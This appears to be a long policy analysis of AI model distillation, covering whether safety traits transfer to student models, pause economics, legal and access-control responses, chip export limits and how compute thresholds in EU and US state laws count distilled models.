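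The transfer is too unreliable to count as a safeguard. It was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and students did not consistently match their teacher in refusing harmful requests. The cautious teacher's students also became more reluctant to take profitable actions that endangered only property. Even so, Tang and Yen's results support the worry about similar flaws in Choi and colleagues' model, since many students of one teacher could share a tendency that nobody notices in the training data. Later training on human preferences made the reckless teacher's students more cautious but did not remove the teacher's influence.

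A copier can instead teach refusals on purpose. In the *SafeSteer* (2026) experiments, the teacher was so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not refuse harmless requests in this way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that some larger and more capable teachers produced less safe students, so a copier that picks the most capable teacher may not get the safest student.

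Some of the leader's protections don't transfer to the student model, whatever it learns. A company that sells access can watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can do that for a model running on someone else's computer. Open weights also let users remove refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains that refusal corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that anyone with the weights can weaken refusal without retraining the model.

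### Can a leader afford to pause?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training or delay release when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing, Qi reports. This argument is weaker if rivals rely on copying than if they do their own research, because copiers soon run out of new material when the leader stops.

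Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year on some index of ability. A follower gains a points a year from its own work, plus d points a year for every point by which it trails. If G is the gap, then

Yearly change in G = 14 − a − dG

The gap settles where the right-hand side is zero, at (14 − a)/d. Followers with different values of a and d can therefore trail by the same distance. One with a = 8 and d = 1.5 settles 4 points behind, and so does one with a = 2 and d = 3. Four points is about three and a half months of the leader's progress, close to the lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

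If the leader stops improving but keeps selling its current model, the 14 drops out of the equation and the follower draws level after

(1/d) × ln(1 + 4d/a) years

The table compares four followers that all start 4 points behind. Once a follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy and advances only at its own pace.

| Follower's own gain a | Copying rate d | Time to draw level | Position after 6 months | Position after 12 months |
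|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 3.4 months | 3.0 points ahead | 10.0 points ahead |
| 8 | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 1.0 point ahead | 5.0 points ahead |
| 2 | 3 | 7.8 months | 0.4 points behind | 0.7 points ahead |
| 0 | 3.5 | Never | 0.7 points behind | 0.1 points behind |

So a pause gains more time when the follower depends more on copying. The difference is small for short pauses, because all four followers are advancing at 14 points a year when the pause begins. After two weeks, the gap is about 3.5 points for all four.

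A leader can also recover a lost lead more easily when the follower depends on copying. If the leader resumes work when the two are level, it regains half of its 4-point lead in about 5.5 months against the follower with a = 8, and in 2.8 months against the one with a = 2. Against a fully independent follower that is just as fast, it never regains the lead.

A leader that slows down without stopping does better still. If it halves its pace to 7 points a year, the follower with a = 8 catches up after about 16 months and then pulls ahead by one point a year. The follower with a = 2 slows down too, and the gap settles at 1.7 points. A leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it improves faster than the follower could on its own.

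The biggest uncertainty is the value of *a*, which nobody outside the companies can measure. The evidence that Chinese developers use copying more as a supplement than as the core of their work suggests that *a* is closer to 8 than to 2. It could also rise during a pause if a follower with nothing left to copy moved its engineers to original research.

The equation also has only one leader. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese developers could train on OpenAI's new models instead, and OpenAI, which doesn't depend on copying Anthropic, would soon move ahead. A leader therefore risks much more by pausing alone than by pausing with the other frontier companies.

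### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such coordination in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access at each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), likewise hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until developers had shared safety standards.

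In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI, and would pace frontier progress more generally. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

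*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In the example, even stopping completely for six weeks would only reduce a 4-point lead to about 2.5 points, and stopping for 90 days would leave a lead of between 1.1 and 1.6 points over the followers with a = 8 and a = 2. Anthropic's steps reduce its lead by less, because the company keeps working on other things in the meantime. Investors did not seem to fear for its lead. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

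Qi warns that if developers have to stop improving a model while they wait for permission to release it, competitors will submit their models earlier to keep their place in the queue, and the public will get worse models on the same date. Amodei's waiting period should cause less of this, because it restricts the use of a model to build its successor and doesn't require the developer to stop improving the model itself. Developers might still hurry to finish each model to start the wait sooner.

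Amodei's claim that a slowdown needn't end the American lead is harder to defend over a year or two. If the leaders stopped for two years, the follower with a = 8 would be 13 points ahead by the end, and even the one with a = 2 would be 2.7 points ahead. If the leaders slowed to half speed, they would keep their lead for the whole two years only against the more dependent follower.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes a similar objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

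Bauschard (2026) makes a different criticism in *The Race to What?*. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead of a few points on an index of ability doesn't automatically bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, a leader could accept a pause long enough to lose its lead.

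*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July, while calling for tighter export controls, Anthropic said Chinese developers were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. This account weakens the case against slowing down. If distillation explains most of their progress, a slowdown by all the leading American companies would slow the Chinese developers too. If it explains little, they would keep advancing, and the United States would need an agreement with China much sooner.

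## Can copying be slowed by law, access rules or chip limits?

A leader that doesn't want to slow down can try to slow its followers instead, with help from courts and governments. In the equation for a pause, a follower gains *a* points a year from its own work and *d* points a year for every point by which it trails. Access controls reduce *d*, because the follower gets less material to copy. Chip limits reduce *a*, because research and training need computing power. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the gap settles at (14 − a)/d. The table shows where a 4-point gap would end up, with the lag in months at the leader's pace.

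| Measure | Follower with a = 8, d = 1.5 | Follower with a = 2, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points, 3.4 months | 4 points, 3.4 months |
| Access controls halve d | 8 points, 6.9 months | 8 points, 6.9 months |
| Chip limits halve a | 6.7 points, 5.7 months | 4.3 points, 3.7 months |
| Both | 13.3 points, 11.4 months | 8.7 points, 7.4 months |

For the $3 billion model in the earlier example, a lag of 6.9 months instead of 3.4 would be worth $1.2 billion to the leader, enough for it to break even instead of losing money. But halving *d* would be difficult, because a follower also learns from published papers and the leader's former employees, which access controls don't affect. Even after controls halved *d*, the gap would widen slowly. The follower with a = 8 would take about 11 months to go from 4 points behind to 6.

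### What the law protects

Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that most intellectual property law doesn't cover what a copier takes through distillation, although politicians often call distillation theft. Copyright protects a model's software code, which customers never see, but not answers that the model wrote by itself, because American law requires a human author. If Congress gave developers copyright in those answers, a company could control what its customers do with text that nobody at the company wrote. Training on a model's answers also doesn't by itself use a patented method, and the leading developers haven't claimed that it does.

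Trade secret law comes closer to preventing copying. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a model's weights and training methods easily qualify. Its ordinary answers are harder to call secret, because the developer sells them to almost anyone who opens an account. The law also allows reverse engineering, in which a buyer studies a product to learn how it works.

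Tishler, a lawyer, nevertheless makes a case for treating large-scale extraction as misappropriation, or wrongly taking a trade secret. On this theory, the secret is everything the model learned in training, which the developer spent billions of dollars to produce and chose not to release. A customer who accepted terms forbidding the training of a rival model is also in a weaker legal position than someone who buys a machine and takes it apart.

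The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. No single quote was a trade secret, but the court held that collecting so many could be improper, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

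Sokhansanj doubts that *Compulife* applies to imitating a model from its answers, because the case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. Someone with enough quotes can reconstruct much of a database of insurance prices, but nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from its answers. The student models in the experiments acquired only part of their teachers' ability.

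The case for misappropriation would be stronger if copiers had obtained something that developers hide from every customer, such as full reasoning traces. Sokhansanj accepts this but says there is no evidence that it is happening. That is too confident, because CNAS reports that the 100,000-query campaign against Google's model was meant to extract its reasoning. A court would need to know whether those queries produced the real hidden traces or only text that resembled them.

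Contract law clearly applies to customers who agreed not to train competing models, but it doesn't apply to a start-up that innocently builds on an open model someone else trained on copied answers. Tishler thinks trade secret law might apply to the start-up if it had reason to know where the model's abilities came from.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, doesn't generally cover a customer who only breaks the terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law as covering entry into parts of a system that are closed to the user, whatever the user's purpose. But Sokhansanj argues that a customer who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut off access may break the law. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to get records from a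 public website. A developer therefore has a better case if it cuts off suspected copiers before suing.

A developer that sued would still have to prove that its rival trained on its model's answers. The rival could say that it collected them only to check its own model, which Elon Musk has described in court as "standard practice". A judgment against a company in China would also be hard to enforce, and lawsuits often take years, far longer than a leading model's price premium lasts. Existing law may make copying riskier, especially for companies with American assets, but it is unlikely to add many months to imitators' lag.

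A new property right in model outputs might do more, but it would also restrict developers that nobody considers a threat to national security. Musk admitted in the same testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and many developers of open models use the technique. Sokhansanj points out that the leading developers learned from open-source software, published research and other people's writing. Giving them broad rights to stop others from doing the same would concentrate the industry further.

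### What providers can do

Developers can act faster than courts by changing what they sell and to whom. They already hide full reasoning traces, but this also makes it harder for honest customers to check how a model reached a medical or legal answer, and it deprives researchers of the traces they use to study whether a model's reasoning is sound. Copiers can still train on final answers and agents' actions, which developers can't hide because customers are paying for them.

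A provider can also alter its responses, for example by rewording them or leaving out steps, so that they still help readers but teach a student model less. These aims conflict because an explanation that is clear to a person is often a good training example too. Experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that such defences protect less than they appear to. Every paying customer would get the altered answers, so even a small loss of quality could cost the provider more than the copying does.

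Identity checks and monitoring put less of a burden on most customers. According to CNAS, providers can look at what customers ask for in their prompts, who holds the account, where the requests come from and how the account is used over time. A developer can see this on its own service, but it may see little when customers use its model through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the models' developers.

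Even an accurate detector can hurt many honest users, because copiers are rare. If 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to copiers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 22,500 copiers and about 50,000 honest customers. If the provider closed every flagged account, more than two-thirds of the closed accounts would belong to honest customers. Researchers would be at particular risk, because someone measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice sends thousands of similar prompts about one subject, much as a copier does. A provider can reduce the harm by asking flagged customers for more information before it closes their accounts, though this gives copiers more time.

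With a staged release, a provider first sells a new model only to customers it has vetted. In the earlier example, the model earned $400 million a month before a copy appeared and $50 million afterwards. If vetted customers account for 60% of sales, two months of restricted release cost $320 million in lost sales. Each month of delay before the copy appears is worth $350 million, so the restriction pays for itself if it delays the copy by about four weeks. It would be less effective against a follower that relies mainly on its own research. Small companies and independent researchers would probably wait longest for access, because vetting them costs as much as vetting a large customer and brings in less money.

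A copier that one provider blocks can turn to another. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot did this after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it. If the models are of similar quality, how much training material a copier can get depends on the provider with the weakest controls.

Shared warnings are meant to prevent this. CNAS proposes a common database of hashes, short codes that a program computes from a text. By comparing hashes, two companies could discover that they had received the same suspicious prompt, without showing each other the text. Technology companies already use hashes to find copies of terrorist material. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have begun to exchange information, but xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June 2026.

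Legal uncertainty has limited this exchange of warnings. Competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law, and another statute restricts what they can disclose about their customers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow warnings would probably be legal, but that company lawyers will remain cautious without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014. But sharing warnings would make mistakes more serious, because a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all of them. Companies would need to recheck each warning themselves and give customers a way to appeal.

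Providers' safeguards against distillation seem to have slowed at least one follower. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but later hoped to release it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason, so they may have contributed to a delay of a month or so. This evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and a company that misses a deadline may prefer to blame others.

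Access controls also have to be nearly complete to have their full effect. Once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model and published its own model's weights, others can train on the published model without using the American company's service. The published model would be less capable than the American one, so controls could still slow these developers down, but no American provider could detect them or close their accounts.

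### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about foreign campaigns to distil American models. According to Just Security, the administration promised in it to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. According to Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the copying and sent a formal message to Beijing.

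The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a U.S. House bill, would as introduced give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities have extracted the abilities of closed American models or supplied false accounts for that purpose. The department would publish a list of the entities that extracted abilities. The president could freeze the U.S. property of either group but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government could offer to withhold sanctions if a developer stopped copying.

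The bill defines an attack broadly. Training a model on answers from a closed American model can count even if the customer used its own name and an ordinary account, provided that the terms of service specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and concentration on particular abilities. Any foreign company that carries out such an attack becomes an "entity of concern", wherever it is based. A French developer of open models could therefore be listed for conduct that would not put xAI, an American company, on the list.

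Critics quoted in SUN MEDIA's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) object that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicitly protect open-source and safety research. The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, all of which involved false accounts.

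The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), puts its cost at about $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, members will have to reintroduce it.

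A second proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, relies on voluntary standards. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for American companies. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, fears that China will stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, as in the waiting game that Katz and Shapiro described, and then spend heavily once American companies falter.

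The Commerce Department can already put foreign companies on its Entity List, which requires American exporters to get a licence before supplying them with controlled goods. H.R. 8283 would require a committee of agencies to vote on adding copiers to the list, though the bill as introduced covers only attacks made after the State Department completes its assessment. The vote would be due within 210 days of the law taking effect, so if the assessment took its full 180 days, the committee would have only 30 days of conduct to consider. The president could still sanction companies for earlier attacks.

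Putting a company on the Entity List would also do little to directly stop it from copying models. CNAS explained in June that the Commerce Department did not treat a model's answers, or cloud computing, as controlled items. A listed company could therefore lose access to American chips, but American providers could still legally sell it answers. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap by passing another bill, the Remote Access Security Act. In the meantime, it wants the president to declare an emergency and forbid American companies from providing AI services to named developers.

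So far the US government has been reluctant to use its strongest powers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of agencies had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List by June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the Commerce Department did list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the reason was suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not distillation.

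In September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Even without retaliation, sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licences for American companies that have built products on Chinese open models, according to Just Security. These companies have no part in the copying and may have chosen the models to save money.

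### Do copiers still need chips?

Supporters of H.R. 8283 describe distillation as a way around chip export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would close a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own. IAPS agrees that copying partly gets around the controls, but cites Anthropic's observation that copying at scale still takes substantial computing power.

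How much a chip limit slows copying depends on the stage of training. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a foreign data centre needs a licence for its American chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If a training run reaches 40% of that, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table uses this rate for a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters.

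| Task | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion copied tokens | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning on 400 billion copied tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.5 days |
| Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just over a year |

Chip limits can do little to slow the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on even 400 billion tokens, the high estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, would take the 750 chips less than a week. But the copier needs a strong base model first, and a year is too long for pre-training if rivals release better models every few months. Reinforcement learning and experiments also take a lot of computation. Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions after the release of K3 suggests that a shortage of computing power can also limit how many customers a developer serves.

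CNAS adds that copying also saves chips because American computers generate the training examples. This saving looks small. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Even if the 750 chips ran at a tenth of full speed, a model of V4-Pro's size could write 400 billion tokens in about six days. The copier gains better text than its own model could write. If Epoch AI's estimate of a severalfold saving is right, that text can also replace some pre-training.

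Chips and copied text are partly substitutes, because copying lets a developer get more ability from the chips it has, and partly complements, because the developer needs chips to turn the text into a competitive product. In the equation for the gap, losing chips can reduce *d* as well as *a*, so chip limits could have some of the effect shown in the last row of the table.

Reports about Moonshot support this. KIberblick, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This would lengthen its average lag even if each new model were as competitive at release as before. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind at each release, and the leaders improve steadily until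 the next one. Its average lag would be six months if it released a model every six months, and nine months if it released one every year. A developer short of chips might also be further behind at release.

These are forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule is only weeks old. Chinese companies may find other chips or learn to use fewer. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the controls may be encouraging the original research that copying had made less attractive, and the leading developers could face a stronger independent rival in a few years.

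The rule also imposes costs outside China. The Business Times reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. An index of the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, though one month of data isn't enough to tell how much of the fall was due to the rule. Lower rental prices would help other developers, including the American leaders, but hurt the data centres' owners.

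### How long controls can hold

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (RAND, August 2026), Sytsma asks how long a government can keep a dangerous AI capability from people it doesn't trust. In the model, each actor weighs the capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it. Once a frontier developer has shown that something is possible, this cost tends to fall, because chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, so a control can weaken even if the government never relaxes it.

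A simple calculation shows why raising the cost buys only a limited amount of time. If the cost falls at a steady rate g, a measure that multiplies it by m delays every actor by

Delay = ln(m)/g

If the cost of matching a frontier model halves every year, a restriction that doubles the cost delays imitators by one year, and one that quadruples it delays them by two. If the cost falls by two-thirds a year, doubling it delays them by only about seven and a half months. Distillation can make the cost fall faster, so access controls may help both by raising the cost now and by slowing its later decline.

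More actors may eventually want a capability than the government is willing to let have it. The government then has to stop the rest, and Sytsma emphasises how quickly the cost of doing so grows. Suppose stopping 10 actors costs $100 million a year, the government can afford $1 billion a year, and the number of actors it must stop doubles every year. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of actors, it reaches the budget limit after 3.3 years. If it grows only with the square root of that number, perhaps because one monitoring system can watch many accounts, it reaches the limit after 6.6 years.

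Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by the steps of the model, the conditions are that falling costs keep drawing in new actors, the number of actors outgrows the access that the regime tolerates, and the burden of enforcement outgrows what the regime can sustain. Governments presumably have least influence over the long-term fall in cost, but they can decide how much access to tolerate and choose cheaper ways to enforce limits on the rest.

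The study recommends using the delay that controls create to prepare for their failure. A model is seldom enough to cause harm by itself. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, for example, would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which governments may be able to restrict long after the model has spread. Software attacks need fewer scarce inputs, so the time is probably better used to strengthen defences against them.

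Whether a delay is long enough depends on its purpose. If a single untrustworthy actor could cause a catastrophe, a control that delays copying by six months is useful only if others can prepare in that time. A leading developer that only wants to recover its costs may need no more than a few extra months.

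## How do training-compute thresholds count a distilled model?

If a developer gets past access controls and brings a copied model to market, safety laws may still require it to test the model and report accidents. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois apply their strictest duties only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Whether a distilled model is covered can depend on whether the law counts only its developer's compute or also the original developer's.

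### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This applies to any provider that offers the model in the EU, regardless of its revenue or home country. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware.

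The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the count implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including a distilled one, if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines anyone who trains a model above this threshold as a "frontier developer", who must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic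 risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's threshold and revenue test but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same threshold, revenue test and reporting deadline. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, the Illinois act requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors every year.

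The revenue test could exempt some copiers from the heavier duties. Moonshot had recurring revenue of about $300 million a year in June 2026. A company of that size would owe only the lighter duties in the three states even if it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, unless its affiliates' revenue took it over the limit.

The United States also briefly had a national threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it on taking office, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article by Pistillo and colleagues.

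### What each law counts

| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Fine-tuning | Generating synthetic data | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Counts | Counts unless the data are public | Excluded |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for heavier duties | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for heavier duties | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
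| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for heavier duties | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The three states use almost the same words to count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. A teacher model that generates training examples neither trains nor modifies the student, so the natural reading excludes the computation used to generate them. The computation used to train the teacher fits the wording even less well.

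The state laws are less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. If the original took more than 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuned version is over the threshold too. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the company doing the fine-tuning may have used very little. A draft of the Illinois bill said the original developer isn't responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting that passage, and the enacted law doesn't contain it.

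The EU's rules are more detailed. The Act's recitals mention pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the European Commission explains in its guidelines how to count the computation used for them. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it should count the computation for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning), and the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

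The guidelines don't say that the student's developer must have run the teacher itself, so on a literal reading, a copier that bought answers from Claude should count the operations Anthropic used to generate them. It would have to guess the number, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. But if somebody had already published the same answers, the copier could leave those operations out, although the student would learn just as much.

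A developer that averages the weights of several specialist models must count the compute used to train them, but one that distils the specialists into a single model, as DeepSeek did for V4, can leave that compute out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute alone is within 3% of the threshold, so counting the specialists' training could take the model over it. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an honest estimate for V4-Pro could fall on either side of the threshold.

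### One student, counted three ways

For a student like the 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, training the base model on 18 trillion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning it on 4 billion tokens copied from the teacher would add about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02%. A teacher with R1's 37 billion active parameters would use about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate those tokens, at two operations per active parameter per token.

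| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
| Also the generation of the copied text | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3.5% |
| Also the teacher's training, if the teacher is R1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 67% | 6.7% |
| Also the teacher's training, if it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 535% | 53% |

The first row uses the American states' method and the second uses the Commission's. They give the same result to two significant figures. No law uses the method in the last two rows. Even that method would leave R1's student below both thresholds, because R1 took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This student would cross the EU's threshold only if its teacher had taken more than 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the states' threshold only if its teacher had taken almost 10²⁶.

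Training on much more text would still leave the total below the EU's threshold. The high estimate for Alibaba's traffic with Claude was 720 billion tokens. If a teacher of R1's size wrote that many tokens and the same student trained on all of them, the total would rise to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under half of the threshold.

The company that fine-tunes the student may have no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules generally apply from 10²³ FLOP of training compute and require, for example, technical documentation and a summary of the training data. But according to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. To reach that threshold, the company would have to fine-tune this student on 6 trillion tokens, or 1,500 times the copied dataset. DeepSeek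 and Moonshot train their own base models, so they can't rely on this exception for their main products.

### When the teacher's work does matter

Generating the text cost little in this example because the teacher was about as large as the student and the dataset was small. In general, if the student trains once on each token and the developer discards nothing, the ratio is

Generation compute / training compute = 2Nₜ / 6Nₛ = Nₜ / 3Nₛ

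where Nₜ and Nₛ are the active parameters of the teacher and the student. A teacher more than three times the student's size uses more computation to write a token than the student uses to learn from it. Discarding nine answers out of ten multiplies the teacher's share by ten.

This matters most to a company that distils its own large model throughout pre-training. Suppose the same 32B student learned from a teacher with 320 billion active parameters on all 18 trillion tokens. The teacher's calculations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold even without the student's own training. The guidelines mention only the generation of synthetic data, which may not include calculating a teacher's probabilities for existing text. But their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which would seem to include the teacher's calculations.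 The EU's method may therefore cover a company that distils its own model but miss one that copies a rival's.

Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training the model, according to an essay Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. If a developer spent 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and another quarter of that on generating private data, its model would cross 10²⁵ under the EU's method. A state that used the same threshold but counted only training would not cover it. Phi-4 is an extreme case, as the essay says, because its developers are known for using so much synthetic data.

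### Computation that the rules miss

When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers have since spread that compute over more models and stages. The essay says that most policies count only the compute used to train a distilled model (the student), not the compute used to train its teacher or to have the teacher generate the material the student learns from. DistilBERT, an early compressed language model, was trained with 3% as much compute as its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance.

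A developer may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, whose quality strongly affects what the main model learns. The EU excludes the reward model's training from the count, and the states don't mention it. Models also help to filter training data and build practice environments. Moonshot used models to create tasks, tools and grading criteria for Kimi K2, and it is unclear how much of that work counts under current rules. A copier can have a rival's model do the same jobs, as Anthropic says some of its customers did with Claude.

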